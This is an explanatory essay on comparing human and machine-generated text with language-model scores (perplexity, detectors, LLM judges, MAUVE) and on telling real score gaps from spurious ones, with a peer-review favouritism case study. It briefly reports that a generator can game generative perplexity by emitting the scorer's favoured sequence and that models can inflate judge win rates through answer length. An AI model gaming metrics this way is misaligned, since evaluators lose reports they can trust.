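# Comparing human and machine-generated text with language-model scores, and how to tell when a score difference is spurious

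## The scores used to compare human and generated text

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next and can write new text from those estimates. Such text has spread widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers, companies and public bodies now often compare it with text that people wrote. A web archive holds billions of pages and a model can generate thousands of passages in an afternoon, which is too much to read, so they usually use a scorer, an automated procedure that takes in a text and returns a number.

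Developers of text generators compare their models' output with human text to see whether it resembles human writing. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), for example, tests models that rewrite machine-written passages in a more human style, and compares the predictability of the rewrites with that of human reference passages. Other researchers estimate how much of the text in circulation is machine-generated. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited.

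Evaluators also grade model answers against human ones. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, gave AI systems 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and had a language model compare each result with a human expert's version. Developers score text to choose what the next model will learn from. When OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 in 2020, it trained a classifier to distinguish sources it trusted (Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to) from raw web pages, then favoured the web pages most like the trusted sources. OpenAI didn't design that filter with generated text in mind, but the web is now partly machine-written. If a similar filter scores generated pages higher or lower than human ones, it changes the mix of training text for future models.

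### From tokens to perplexity

Language models process and produce text as tokens. A token is often a whole short word, but it can also be a fragment of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a line break. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model generates text. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the tokens produced so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples one. The program appends that token and repeats the step.

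A decoding setting determines how the model picks each token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. All three methods exclude the least probable tokens, which is one reason generated text tends to be easy for a model to predict.

The same probabilities can be used to score a finished text. An evaluator runs the text through the model and records the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero when the probability is close to 1 and large when the probability is close to 0. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

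Take a text of three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, with a mean of 2 bits. The mean log-likelihood is the same quantity with the sign reversed, −2 bits per token. Perplexity undoes the logarithm: 2 to the power of 2, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. The general formula, for a text of N tokens, is

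PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

with natural logarithms, as most software computes it. The example then has a mean surprisal of about 1.39 instead of 2, and the perplexity is still 4.

Averaging hides how much predictability varies from token to token. Three tokens with a probability of 0.25 each would also give a perplexity of 4, although that text is evenly predictable and the first text is not. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model as well as the text. In *SOL* (2026), when GPT-2 Large is the scoring model, text sampled from GPT-2 Large gets a better perplexity than text from GPT-2 XL, a larger and more capable model.

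### What each kind of scorer measures

Likelihood scores, the simplest family, measure how well a scoring model predicts a text, expressed as a mean log-likelihood or a perplexity. Researchers originally used perplexity to compare models, holding the text fixed and looking for the model that predicted it best. To compare human and generated text, they instead hold the model fixed and vary the text. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) defines generative perplexity as the perplexity of a generator's samples under a separate reference model. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports that it has become the standard measure for diffusion language models, a newer type of generator that does not write one token after another and whose own likelihoods are intractable. The paper also explains that generative perplexity is a poor guide to quality because a generator can minimise it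 by always emitting the sequence that the scoring model rates most likely.

In the rewriting experiment in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, the human reference text has a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2. Rewrites from two versions of the BART model score 26.69 and 27.15, while those from the much larger Mistral-7B score 9.03. Treating low perplexity as a measure of good writing would give the odd result that Mistral-7B writes far better than the humans. The paper attributes Mistral-7B's low score to over-smooth prose, but notes that register and sentence structure may explain part of it. BART's scores are close to the human score, but this is weak evidence that its writing is human-like, because very different texts can have the same average.

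Detectors score texts for signs of machine involvement. Some are trained on texts labelled as human or generated, while others need no such training and use the likelihoods that off-the-shelf models assign to the text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* uses a trained detector, an open model from Pangram that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). The researchers counted every page scoring 0.2 or above as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing. They chose this cut-off so that their results would closely match those of Pangram's commercial product, not because machine writing begins at 0.2 on the scale.

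With that rule, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues ran the same open detector a month later on pages from the same archive and estimated a prevalence of 32.8% among pages wholly in English. They also used a second detector, corrected for the error rates of both, sampled differently, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Any of these choices could account for some of the gap between their estimate and the raw 10%.

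A judge is a general-purpose language model that an evaluator prompts with criteria and a text to assess. The prompt usually includes the task too, and sometimes a rubric or source documents. The judge's output stands in for the opinion of a competent human reader. The simplest method is to rate one text at a time. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 512 generated samples from 1 to 10 on criteria such as whether each kept to its topic without contradiction. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also puts each response in a separate prompt, because judges given two answers together can favour one for its position. A rubric splits the rating into smaller criteria. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 marked Google's AI-written medical summaries against 41,180 separate criteria, with one request for each.

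The alternative is a pairwise comparison. The judge used by Zeinali and colleagues receives the task, the rubric, the source material and two anonymous pieces of work, one from an expert and one from an AI system, with their order balanced across comparisons. It returns a preference or a tie, and the AI system's success rate is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The rate depends on how the experts worked. The model GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts who had used AI only about half as often as it matched or beat experts working alone.

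*GDPval* (2025), which introduced those 220 tasks, reports that its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared the ratings that judges of varying capability gave to expert human writing and to model writing, and found that the weak judges could not tell the two apart.

Quality classifiers are small models that score a text's quality from the text alone, using little enough compute to run over billions of pages. The meaning of the score depends on the training labels. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 learned to score pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had shared. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection from 2024, used a small classifier trained to reproduce one large language model's ratings of sample pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. The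 collection kept the pages that the classifier scored 3 or more.

The last family of scores compares whole collections of texts. Average perplexity, as *SOL* points out, is still an average of separate scores, so it wouldn't penalize a generator for writing the same plausible paragraph a thousand times. Whole-collection measures are meant to detect that repetition. The best known, MAUVE, converts every text in both collections into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, groups all the texts into clusters, and compares how each collection spreads over the clusters. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes the result as a score between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean a close match. *ELF* (2026) used MAUVE to compare about 5,120 samples from each generator with a million blocks of web text, and the paper's own model reached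 0.831 at best. That figure is hard to interpret as a percentage because, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns, the score depends on sample size, so even two samples from the same source may not reach 1.0.

Another kind of collection measure directly estimates the share of text that is AI-generated. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) treats a scientific paper as a mixture of human and AI-generated sentences, and solves for the mixing proportion that makes the observed sentences most likely. This gives an estimated AI-generated fraction for the paper without classifying individual sentences.

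### How far a score separates two groups

Evaluators need to measure how well a detector's scores separate human from generated text. Suppose a detector gives four human texts scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four generated texts scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If it labels every text scoring above 0.5 as machine-generated, it labels all four generated texts correctly but also flags the human text at 0.7. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector labels as machine-generated, which is 25% here.

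The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a cut-off score. For example, four generated texts and four human texts make 16 pairs. If the generated text scores higher in 15 of them and lower in the other, the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

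Macro-F1 starts from the labels. For the generated class, precision is the share of flagged texts that really are generated (4 of 5), and recall is the share of generated texts that the detector flags (4 of 4). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 0.89. The same calculation for the human class, with a precision of 3 in 3 and a recall of 3 in 4, gives 0.86. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two class scores, 0.87. Moving the cut-off to 0.75 has a curious effect:

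| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25% | 0% |
| Generated texts flagged | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| F1, generated class | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1, human class | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Macro-F1 is the same in both columns, but only the first has a human-written text, the one at 0.7, wrongly labeled as machine-generated.

Averaging F1 over both classes matters when one class dominates the test set. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, tested 15 publicly available detector variants and found that F1 for the generated class rises with the share of generated texts in the test set, while AUROC stays stable. In the training portion of RAID, a large public benchmark, 97.1% of the texts are generated. A detector that labelled every text as generated would score an F1 of about 0.985 for the generated class on such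 a mix, but its macro-F1, the average over both classes, would be 0.49, its AUROC 0.5 and its false positive rate 100%.

The same measures are used outside detection. *Does the Citation Matter?* uses macro-F1 to measure how well its judge agrees with physicians, with "criterion met" and "criterion not met" as the two classes, and reports 0.707. These measures show the degree of separation or agreement but not its cause. If all the human texts in the invented example were forum posts and all the generated ones were essays, an AUROC of 0.94 could come from genre alone.

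### Origin and what a scorer can see

Geng and Poibeau (2025) note in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that human and generated text differ by definition in how they are produced, but an evaluator has only the finished text, and there the two overlap considerably. A person and a model can both write "The meeting starts at nine", and a deterministic scorer given the same context must assign both copies the same score. Longer texts seldom match word for word, and generated ones may contain many statistical patterns typical of a model, but these patterns are still properties of the wording. A scorer can also use formatting, and a judge may have the task and source documents as well, but neither can observe how the text was written.

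Definitions of machine-generated text vary. One survey that Geng and Poibeau cite counts any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Wu and colleagues include only output that is cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, so strictly speaking, a model's incoherent output would not count. Their definition therefore depends partly on the text's quality, although the category was supposed to describe its origin.

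To test the effect of light editing, Geng and Poibeau had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, using four slightly different prompts. A detector gave Turing's original a 33% chance of being machine-generated, and ten of the twenty machine versions scored lower than that. GPT-3.5's polished version scored 27% when the prompt didn't include "please" and 79% when it did. Sampling alone may produce a difference that large, so a test with one paragraph and one output per prompt can't show that "please" caused it. The results do show that texts with the same kind of origin can get low or high scores.

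Evaluators who know a text's origin generally know it from a generation log, from watching the writer work, or from the text's date, rather than from a score. Visokay and colleagues use web pages from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors flag human writing, assuming that language models wrote hardly any of those pages. For a recent text with no such record, a score may be the only evidence of origin. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies having used AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

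## Deciding what a score difference is meant to show

An evaluator who finds that generated text scores higher than human text could be trying to answer at least four questions:

- Is the generated text better?
- Does it resemble the output of known models?
- Did a machine write it?
- Would the same task have scored differently if the other kind of author had done it?

Researchers can easily collect evidence on one of these questions and report it as an answer to another. For example, a detector measures how closely a text resembles known model output. Inferring who wrote the text requires further information, such as how often the detector flags human writing. *What Is Your Estimand?* recommends that researchers define the quantity they want to estimate, the estimand, precisely and without reference to any statistical model.

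The answers differed in one experiment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. In one condition, the models received the same instructions as the writers in a prompt. In the other, the researchers first further trained (fine-tuned) ChatGPT on an author's complete works.

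| | Prompted AI text | Fine-tuned AI text |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, writing quality (odds ratio) | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, writing quality (odds ratio) | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| Share that the Pangram detector flagged | 97% | 3% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text. The detector caught nearly all of the prompted excerpts and almost none of the fine-tuned ones, although models wrote both. It flagged no human excerpts. Trained readers strongly preferred the human writing to the prompted text, while general readers preferred the prompted text. The general readers also barely agreed among themselves on quality, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained readers (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect).

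### The same task with a different author

The question about doing the same task is causal. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a standard way to write such questions, which he credits to Donald Rubin. A unit u that could receive either of two treatments, t or c, has two potential outcomes: Yₜ(u), its response to t, and Y꜀(u), its response to c. The causal effect is the difference between them.

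To apply this to writing, let the unit be a task, such as summarising a given report for a general reader. The treatments are having a model do it and having a person do it, and the outcome is the score of the resulting text. With the format f and the length ℓ held fixed, the average effect of authorship is

τ(f, ℓ) = E[ Y_model(u, f, ℓ) − Y_human(u, f, ℓ) ]

where E is the average over the tasks of interest.

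The unit has to be the task, not the finished text, because Holland requires that each unit could have received either treatment. A finished text has already been written by a person or a model, and having a person retype it would only produce a copy with the same score.

Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. If the alternative is "a person", that could mean an MFA graduate, a hurried student or an expert with an AI assistant, and each choice defines a different effect. Zeinali and colleagues' results for GLM 5.2, for instance, depended heavily on whether the experts had used AI.

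Nobody can observe the outcomes of two treatments on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who has spent a year on one arithmetic course can't go back and spend that year on another. With a writing task, an evaluator can come close to observing both outcomes by giving the same brief to a person and to a model, as long as neither sees the other's text. The result is still one draft from one person and one sample from one model, and another writer or another run would have produced something else. For a web page that already exists, only one of the two versions is available.

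Evaluators who work with existing texts usually compare the two group averages instead. If the effect of authorship is the same for every task, Holland's algebra splits the gap between those averages into two parts:

observed gap = effect of authorship + (average human score on the models' tasks − average human score on the humans' tasks)

Suppose the human sample is forum replies with an average rating of 5, and the generated sample is essays with an average rating of 7. If people asked to write those essays would also have averaged 7, the term in brackets is 2 and the effect of authorship is zero. The evaluator can't calculate that term from the two samples, because neither contains essays written by people. Assigning tasks to authors at random makes the term zero on average, so randomised comparisons are much easier to interpret.

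### Spurious gaps and real ones

A score difference is spurious only relative to a claim about what it shows. If only the human texts came from PDFs, and leftover line breaks affect the scores, the resulting gap correctly reflects a difference in formatting. It becomes spurious when the evaluator presents it as a difference in writing quality, because reflowing the text would remove the gap without changing a word.

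Other gaps reflect real differences in style. *LLM-REVal* (2025) finds that research papers written by language models are shorter than those written by people, with shorter sentences and paragraphs. It also reports higher lexical diversity, with distinct words making up 43% of the words in the model-written papers and 26% in the human ones. But the proportion of distinct words tends to fall as a text grows, because common words recur, so some of this gap may come from the model-written papers being shorter. The difference in length is still a real difference in style, but the percentages may not show that the model-written papers have a richer vocabulary.

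There are also real differences in quality that authorship did not cause. Suppose inexperienced researchers use language models more than experienced ones do, and would have written weaker papers anyway. Papers with signs of model use would then deserve their lower ratings, and an editor could use those signs to predict which submissions were weak. But the pattern would not be evidence that any of the papers would have been better if written without a model.

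### Apparent favouritism in peer review

A large study of peer review shows how hard these possibilities are to separate. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, to find out whether reviewers who use large language models (LLMs) are especially kind to papers whose authors also used them. The main analysis uses ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR keeps rejected papers public. ICLR reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10.

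Sharma and colleagues had no record of who had used a model, so they inferred it from word frequencies, which they used to estimate α, the model's share of a document's text. They labelled any paper or review with α above 0.15 "LLM-aided" and everything else "human". The label is therefore a detector score with a cut-off, and it measures how closely the text resembles the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the models behind the reference vocabulary. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), which introduced the method, used it to estimate one share for a whole collection, because detectors were unstable on single documents. Sharma and colleagues applied it to single documents, and took their reference frequencies from the abstracts of computer science papers, which are a different genre from reviews. At the latest ICLR in their data, 3.31% of papers crossed the cut-off. If the method wrongly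 flagged 1% of human papers, about three in ten of the "LLM-aided" papers would be human-written.

The average ratings in the four combinations were:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-aided reviews had higher scores than other reviews for both LLM-aided and unaided papers, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for LLM-aided papers. This looks like favouritism and resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text from its own model family.

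Sharma and colleagues then fitted a regression to 74,414 pairs:

rating = β₀ + β₁·(LLM-aided paper) + β₂·(LLM-aided review) + β₃·(both) + subject area

Human reviewers rated LLM-aided papers almost a point lower than human papers (β₁ = −0.962). Human papers scored slightly higher in LLM-aided reviews than in human reviews (β₂ = +0.253). LLM-aided reviews were more lenient still when the paper was also LLM-aided, by a further 0.376 points (the interaction β₃, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.221 to 0.532). Only 685 of the pairs combined an LLM-aided paper with an LLM-aided review. Controlling for subject area hardly changed the raw interaction of 0.38, so differences between fields don't explain it.

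The regression still compares different papers. To avoid this, the researchers took the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average LLM-aided rating. The mean difference was 0.340 for the 405 LLM-aided papers and 0.244 for the 10,540 human papers. The gap between these means was 0.096, about a quarter of the regression estimate. Its p-value was 0.058 in a one-tailed test, which counts only favouritism in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give roughly 0.12.

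### Why pairing reviews of the same paper is not enough

Subtracting two ratings of the same paper cancels anything that shifts both by the same amount, but not the effect of paper quality, which changes the difference between them.

To measure quality, Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and grouped the papers by its rating. When that review gave a paper 3 or less, LLM-aided reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above the remaining human reviews. The difference nearly disappeared for better papers. LLM-aided papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group (173 of 2,768) but only 2.2% of the strongest (29 of 1,316), so a reviewer who is lenient to all weak papers will seem lenient to LLM-aided ones.

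About 52% of the LLM-aided papers in this analysis were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human papers. Suppose LLM-aided reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group, whoever wrote it, and nothing to any other paper. The average bonus is then 0.23 points for LLM-aided papers and 0.12 for human ones. That is a gap of 0.11 without any favouritism, close to the measured gap of 0.096. But human papers gained 0.244 on average, so papers outside the weakest group must have gained something too. If a small bonus for those papers makes up the difference, the predicted gap falls to about 0.07, which is still most of the measured gap.

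Comparing papers within each quality group gives the following results:

| Rating in the set-aside review | LLM-aided papers | Human papers | Extra leniency towards LLM-aided papers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or below | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 | 0.292 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 | 0.524 |
| 8 or above | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 | 0.137 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and one is negative. Their average, weighted by the number of LLM-aided papers, is about +0.05. The samples are small, though, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group with 29 LLM-aided papers.

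The same arithmetic is even clearer for reviews written entirely by a model. When the researchers had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, it rated LLM-aided papers 2.248 points above the human reviewers and human papers 1.623 points above them. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and ratings that uniform can produce this difference of +0.625 without any favouritism. For example, a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 would be 2.5 points above people who rated a paper 4 and 1.5 points above people who rated a paper 5, and so would seem a full point kinder to the weaker paper. Human reviewers at ICLR 2025 rated LLM-aided papers about 0.9 points lower than human papers, so a constant rating would produce an apparent favouritism of about 0.9, more than GPT-4o showed.

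Sharma and colleagues conclude that the interaction is spurious. The evidence supports them on most of the original 0.376, but some results fit less well. When they ran the regression separately in each quality group, the interaction was about 0.5 and statistically significant for mid-quality papers. At NeurIPS 2025, where nearly all the available papers had been accepted, it was +0.183 on a six-point scale (p = 0.031). They also cite accepted ICLR papers, for which the interaction was +0.134 and not statistically significant, but the confidence interval (−0.120 to 0.387) includes the original 0.376. Acceptance also depends on the ratings, which are the outcome under study, so looking only at accepted papers can distort the comparison. A small amount of favouritism remains possible.

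Pairing also doesn't control for differences between reviewers. People who use a model for their reviews may be more lenient, or more rushed, than people who don't. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by randomly assigning willing ICML 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs or one that allowed limited use. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

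This is good evidence that the policy hardly affected scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of LLM use, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram classified 48% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed the behaviour of only 13 reviewers in 100, an average effect at the top of the interval would mean a change of about half a point for each of them. The experiment also didn't separate LLM-aided papers from human ones, so it can't test for favouritism.

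### Finding a quality measure to control for

Controlling for quality requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the scorer under test. If Sharma and colleagues had grouped papers by their LLM-aided ratings, any favouritism in the ratings would also have affected which papers went into each group. A set-aside human review avoids that circularity, but it has two weaknesses.

One is that a single review is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. Since LLM-aided papers receive lower ratings overall, an LLM-aided paper rated 5 is probably somewhat weaker than a human paper rated 5. Grouping by one rating therefore removes only part of the difference in quality. The regressions within groups are consistent with this. Even among papers with a set-aside rating of 3 or less, the other human reviewers rated LLM-aided papers about a point lower.

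The other is that human reviewers may have their own preferences. Suppose they dislike the style of model-written prose and take off half a point for it. A reviewer who ignored style would then look half a point too kind to LLM-aided papers. With only two groups of raters, favouritism in one would produce the same score difference as hostility in the other, so telling them apart takes a third measure, such as whether a paper's proofs are correct or its experiments replicate. The choice of human raters also matters. With Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers, an evaluator would reach opposite conclusions about prompted text depending on whether the standard of quality was the MFA-trained readers or the general readers.

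### Confounders and consequences of authorship

Using a model may make a paper better or worse, so whether to control for quality depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know whether reviewers using LLMs rate equally good papers differently has to compare papers of equal quality. But if the question is whether using a model changes a paper's rating, controlling for quality would remove much of the effect.

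*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains the distinction with causal diagrams. A common cause of the treatment and the outcome is a good control, since leaving it out biases the estimate. A mediator, which lies on the path from treatment to outcome, is a bad control when estimating the total effect, because holding it fixed blocks part of that effect. Controlling for a proxy of the mediator introduces some of the same bias.

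For text, a useful check is whether something was settled before the writing began. The genre, the task and the writer's experience usually were, so they can be confounders. Fluency, vocabulary and sentence length come out of the writing, so they are usually consequences of authorship. Length can be either: a 450-word limit in the brief applies to both authors in advance, but without a limit, a model's longer answer is part of what the model did. (Being settled in advance doesn't make something a good control in every case. Cinelli and colleagues give examples where controlling for an earlier variable creates bias.)

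Suppose readers rate generated summaries higher than human ones because the generated ones are more fluent. An evaluator who adjusts for fluency may find no remaining gap and report that authorship makes no difference, even though the summaries are better to read because a model wrote them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares human scientific texts with versions revised by a model, and finds that readers favoured the revised versions most strongly for clarity and excitement. Adjusting for clarity in that comparison would likewise remove one of the revision's main effects.

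For example, in a separate part of their experiment, Kim and colleagues randomised papers between the two policies, and senior reviewers rated the quality of the reviews. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 250 characters longer, and their quality ratings averaged 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Because the assignment was random, the 0.08 difference estimates the policy's effect without further adjustment. Adjusting for review length cut the difference to 0.04, but the policy itself had made the reviews longer, so the smaller figure would at best estimate the part of the effect that isn't due to length. That part may be worth knowing, since an earlier experiment they cite found that people gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. Kim and colleagues present the adjustment as exploratory.

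Sometimes the adjusted quantity is the one the evaluator wants. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. One model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. They asked what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length, treated length as a mediator, and used a regression to remove its contribution. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. They state the new question openly, and it suits a benchmark that people could otherwise game by asking models for longer answers.

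A score difference that remains after adjustment is also informative, within limits. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares fact-checking notes written by people and by language models on the social network X. The models' notes were rated more helpful, and their advantage stayed about the same after the analysis controlled for length, number of citations, readability, emotional tone and toxicity. These features therefore probably don't explain the advantage. If it had disappeared, the right conclusion would have been that the advantage came from these features, not that authorship had no effect.

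Comparing only texts with similar embeddings (lists of numbers of the kind MAUVE uses) does not work as a way to control for everything at once when the embeddings also encode the treatment, as *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows. The paper's examples concern properties such as positive sentiment, but its result applies to any two groups of texts. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in telling the groups apart from the embedding. Then the share of texts whose chance of belonging to one group, estimated from the embedding, lies between a and 1 − a is at most R/a.

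If human and generated texts can be told apart by their embeddings with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of the texts have between a 10% and 90% chance of being generated. The other 90% or more have almost no counterparts in the other group, so any adjusted comparison for them relies on extrapolation. To avoid this, Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding. That works for sentiment, where a list of words such as "loved" and "hated" can define the treatment. Nobody has such a list for machine authorship, which can affect every sentence, so it is safer to match the task, genre and writer before anyone writes or scores the texts.

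## Matching the two samples by source, genre, writer and task

Researchers usually download human text from websites or archives and request generated text through a model's programming interface. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 papers and found that the human text usually came from whatever was available, with no control over the task, the editorial rules or the place of publication.

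The human texts in such a sample share more than human authorship. Articles from a news archive follow a house style, and an editor has revised them. They may also be years old, because evaluators often choose texts from before ChatGPT to be confident that people wrote them. The generated texts are recent, unedited responses to a prompt that the evaluator wrote. Any of these differences could confound the comparison.

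Pairing each human text with a generated one on the same subject helps, but the tasks can still differ. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (*Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, 2025) note that datasets typically prompt the model with part of the information in a finished human text. The person decided what to write about and how to organise it, while the model worked from something like a title.

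### A classifier that knows only the source

In Kirichenko's own collection of 1,882 Russian documents, no source supplied both human and generated text, so a document's source alone reveals which kind it is. Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra) wrote 1,079 analytical articles, commercial texts and SEO pages, which aim to rank well in search engines. The 803 human documents all appeared before 2022 and include SEO pages, news, scientific papers, free-form prose and translations. SEO pages are the only genre found in both groups.

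Kirichenko trained simple classifiers to separate human from generated texts, giving each classifier different information. Each of the 18 test splits held out a whole group of documents, such as one genre or one model's output. Thirteen of the test sets contained both kinds of text, which is necessary to compute an AUROC.

| Information given to the classifier | Median AUROC | Median false positive rate |
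|---|---|---|
| Source identifier only | 1.0000 | 100% |
| 22 style features | 0.9973 | 3.8% |
| Four formatting features | 0.9775 | 1.2% |
| Genre only | 0.67 | 100% |
| Length only | 0.44 | 63% |

The source-only classifier had no access to the words of the texts, yet it ranked them better than the classifier with 22 style features. At a cut-off of 0.5, however, it labelled every human text from an unfamiliar source as machine-written. These results are compatible. Suppose a classifier gives texts from familiar model sources a score of 0.9 and texts from any unfamiliar source a default score of 0.6. Every generated text then outranks every human text from a new website, for an AUROC of 1.0, but all those human texts also score above 0.5 and are labelled machine-written.

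Length can't explain the separation, since an AUROC of 0.44 is slightly worse than guessing. Source can explain it, because the style classifier may have learned to recognise the websites. Its score of 0.9973 is therefore not good evidence that human and generated writing differ in style.

Kirichenko kept news, scientific papers and translations out of the training data in every split. One split also held out the SEO pages, which left only 180 pieces of free-form prose as human training texts. The resulting classifier flagged 31% of the human test texts as machine-written, including 52% of the scientific papers. It had probably learned to tell loose prose from formal, commercial writing, which would lead it to classify a scientific paper as machine-written.

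### Changing the brief but not the author

Kirichenko's main experiment avoids the problem of separate sources by comparing generated texts with each other. Each model wrote about the same 45 topics twice under each of three briefs: a neutral one, one with strict editorial rules, and one with instructions to avoid typical features of machine text. In each comparison, the model and topic were the same and only the wording of the task differed.

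Four scorers then measured how machine-like the texts were. The first, a style index, adds up countable features using weights that Kirichenko fixed in advance. The second, a classifier, learned its weights for the same features from the data. The third is the average surprisal under an open Russian-language model, with higher values meaning less machine-like text. The fourth, a judge, rates each text from 0 to 100.

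| Scorer | Avoidance brief minus neutral brief | The same, without structural features | Strict brief minus neutral brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style index (0–100) | −1.77 | +2.03 | +3.28 |
| Classifier (probability) | −0.094 | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.052 |
| Surprisal per token | +0.114 | not applicable | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Judge (0–100) | +0.515 | not applicable | +0.513 (not significant after correction) |

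The avoidance brief made the texts less machine-like according to the first three scorers and more machine-like according to the judge. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The index result depended on including structural features such as headings and lists. Without them, the same texts scored as more machine-like.

These effects are small. The judge gave 86% of all texts one of two scores, and its three runs on the same text spanned 4.8 points on average, so a half-point shift shows up only when averaged over hundreds of pairs. Small effects still matter when the gap under study is also small. The strict and avoidance briefs differ by about five index points, so comparing human texts with texts from only one of those briefs could give a result that is wrong by a similar amount.

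Kirichenko planned the comparison between briefs before collecting the data, but specified the last three scorers in detail only after seeing the index results. The classifier's figures come from 15 SEO tasks, while the other scorers' figures come from all 45 tasks. Because the classifier and the index use the same features, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorers. Kirichenko worked alone, owns the index, labelled the human sources and supplied six of the human documents.

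The data also don't separate genre from register (how formal the writing is). The style classifier had a median false positive rate of 6.6% on human scientific papers, against 3.8% on human texts overall. The texts labelled as formal were exactly the scientific papers, so the difference could come from formality, subject matter or the journals' conventions.

The type of task can matter much more than the wording of a brief. Kirichenko cites CoAT, a collection of 246,000 human-written and machine-generated Russian texts, in which a detector identified freely generated text with 99% accuracy, paraphrases with 77% and machine translations with 62%. CoAT also used different models for different tasks, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

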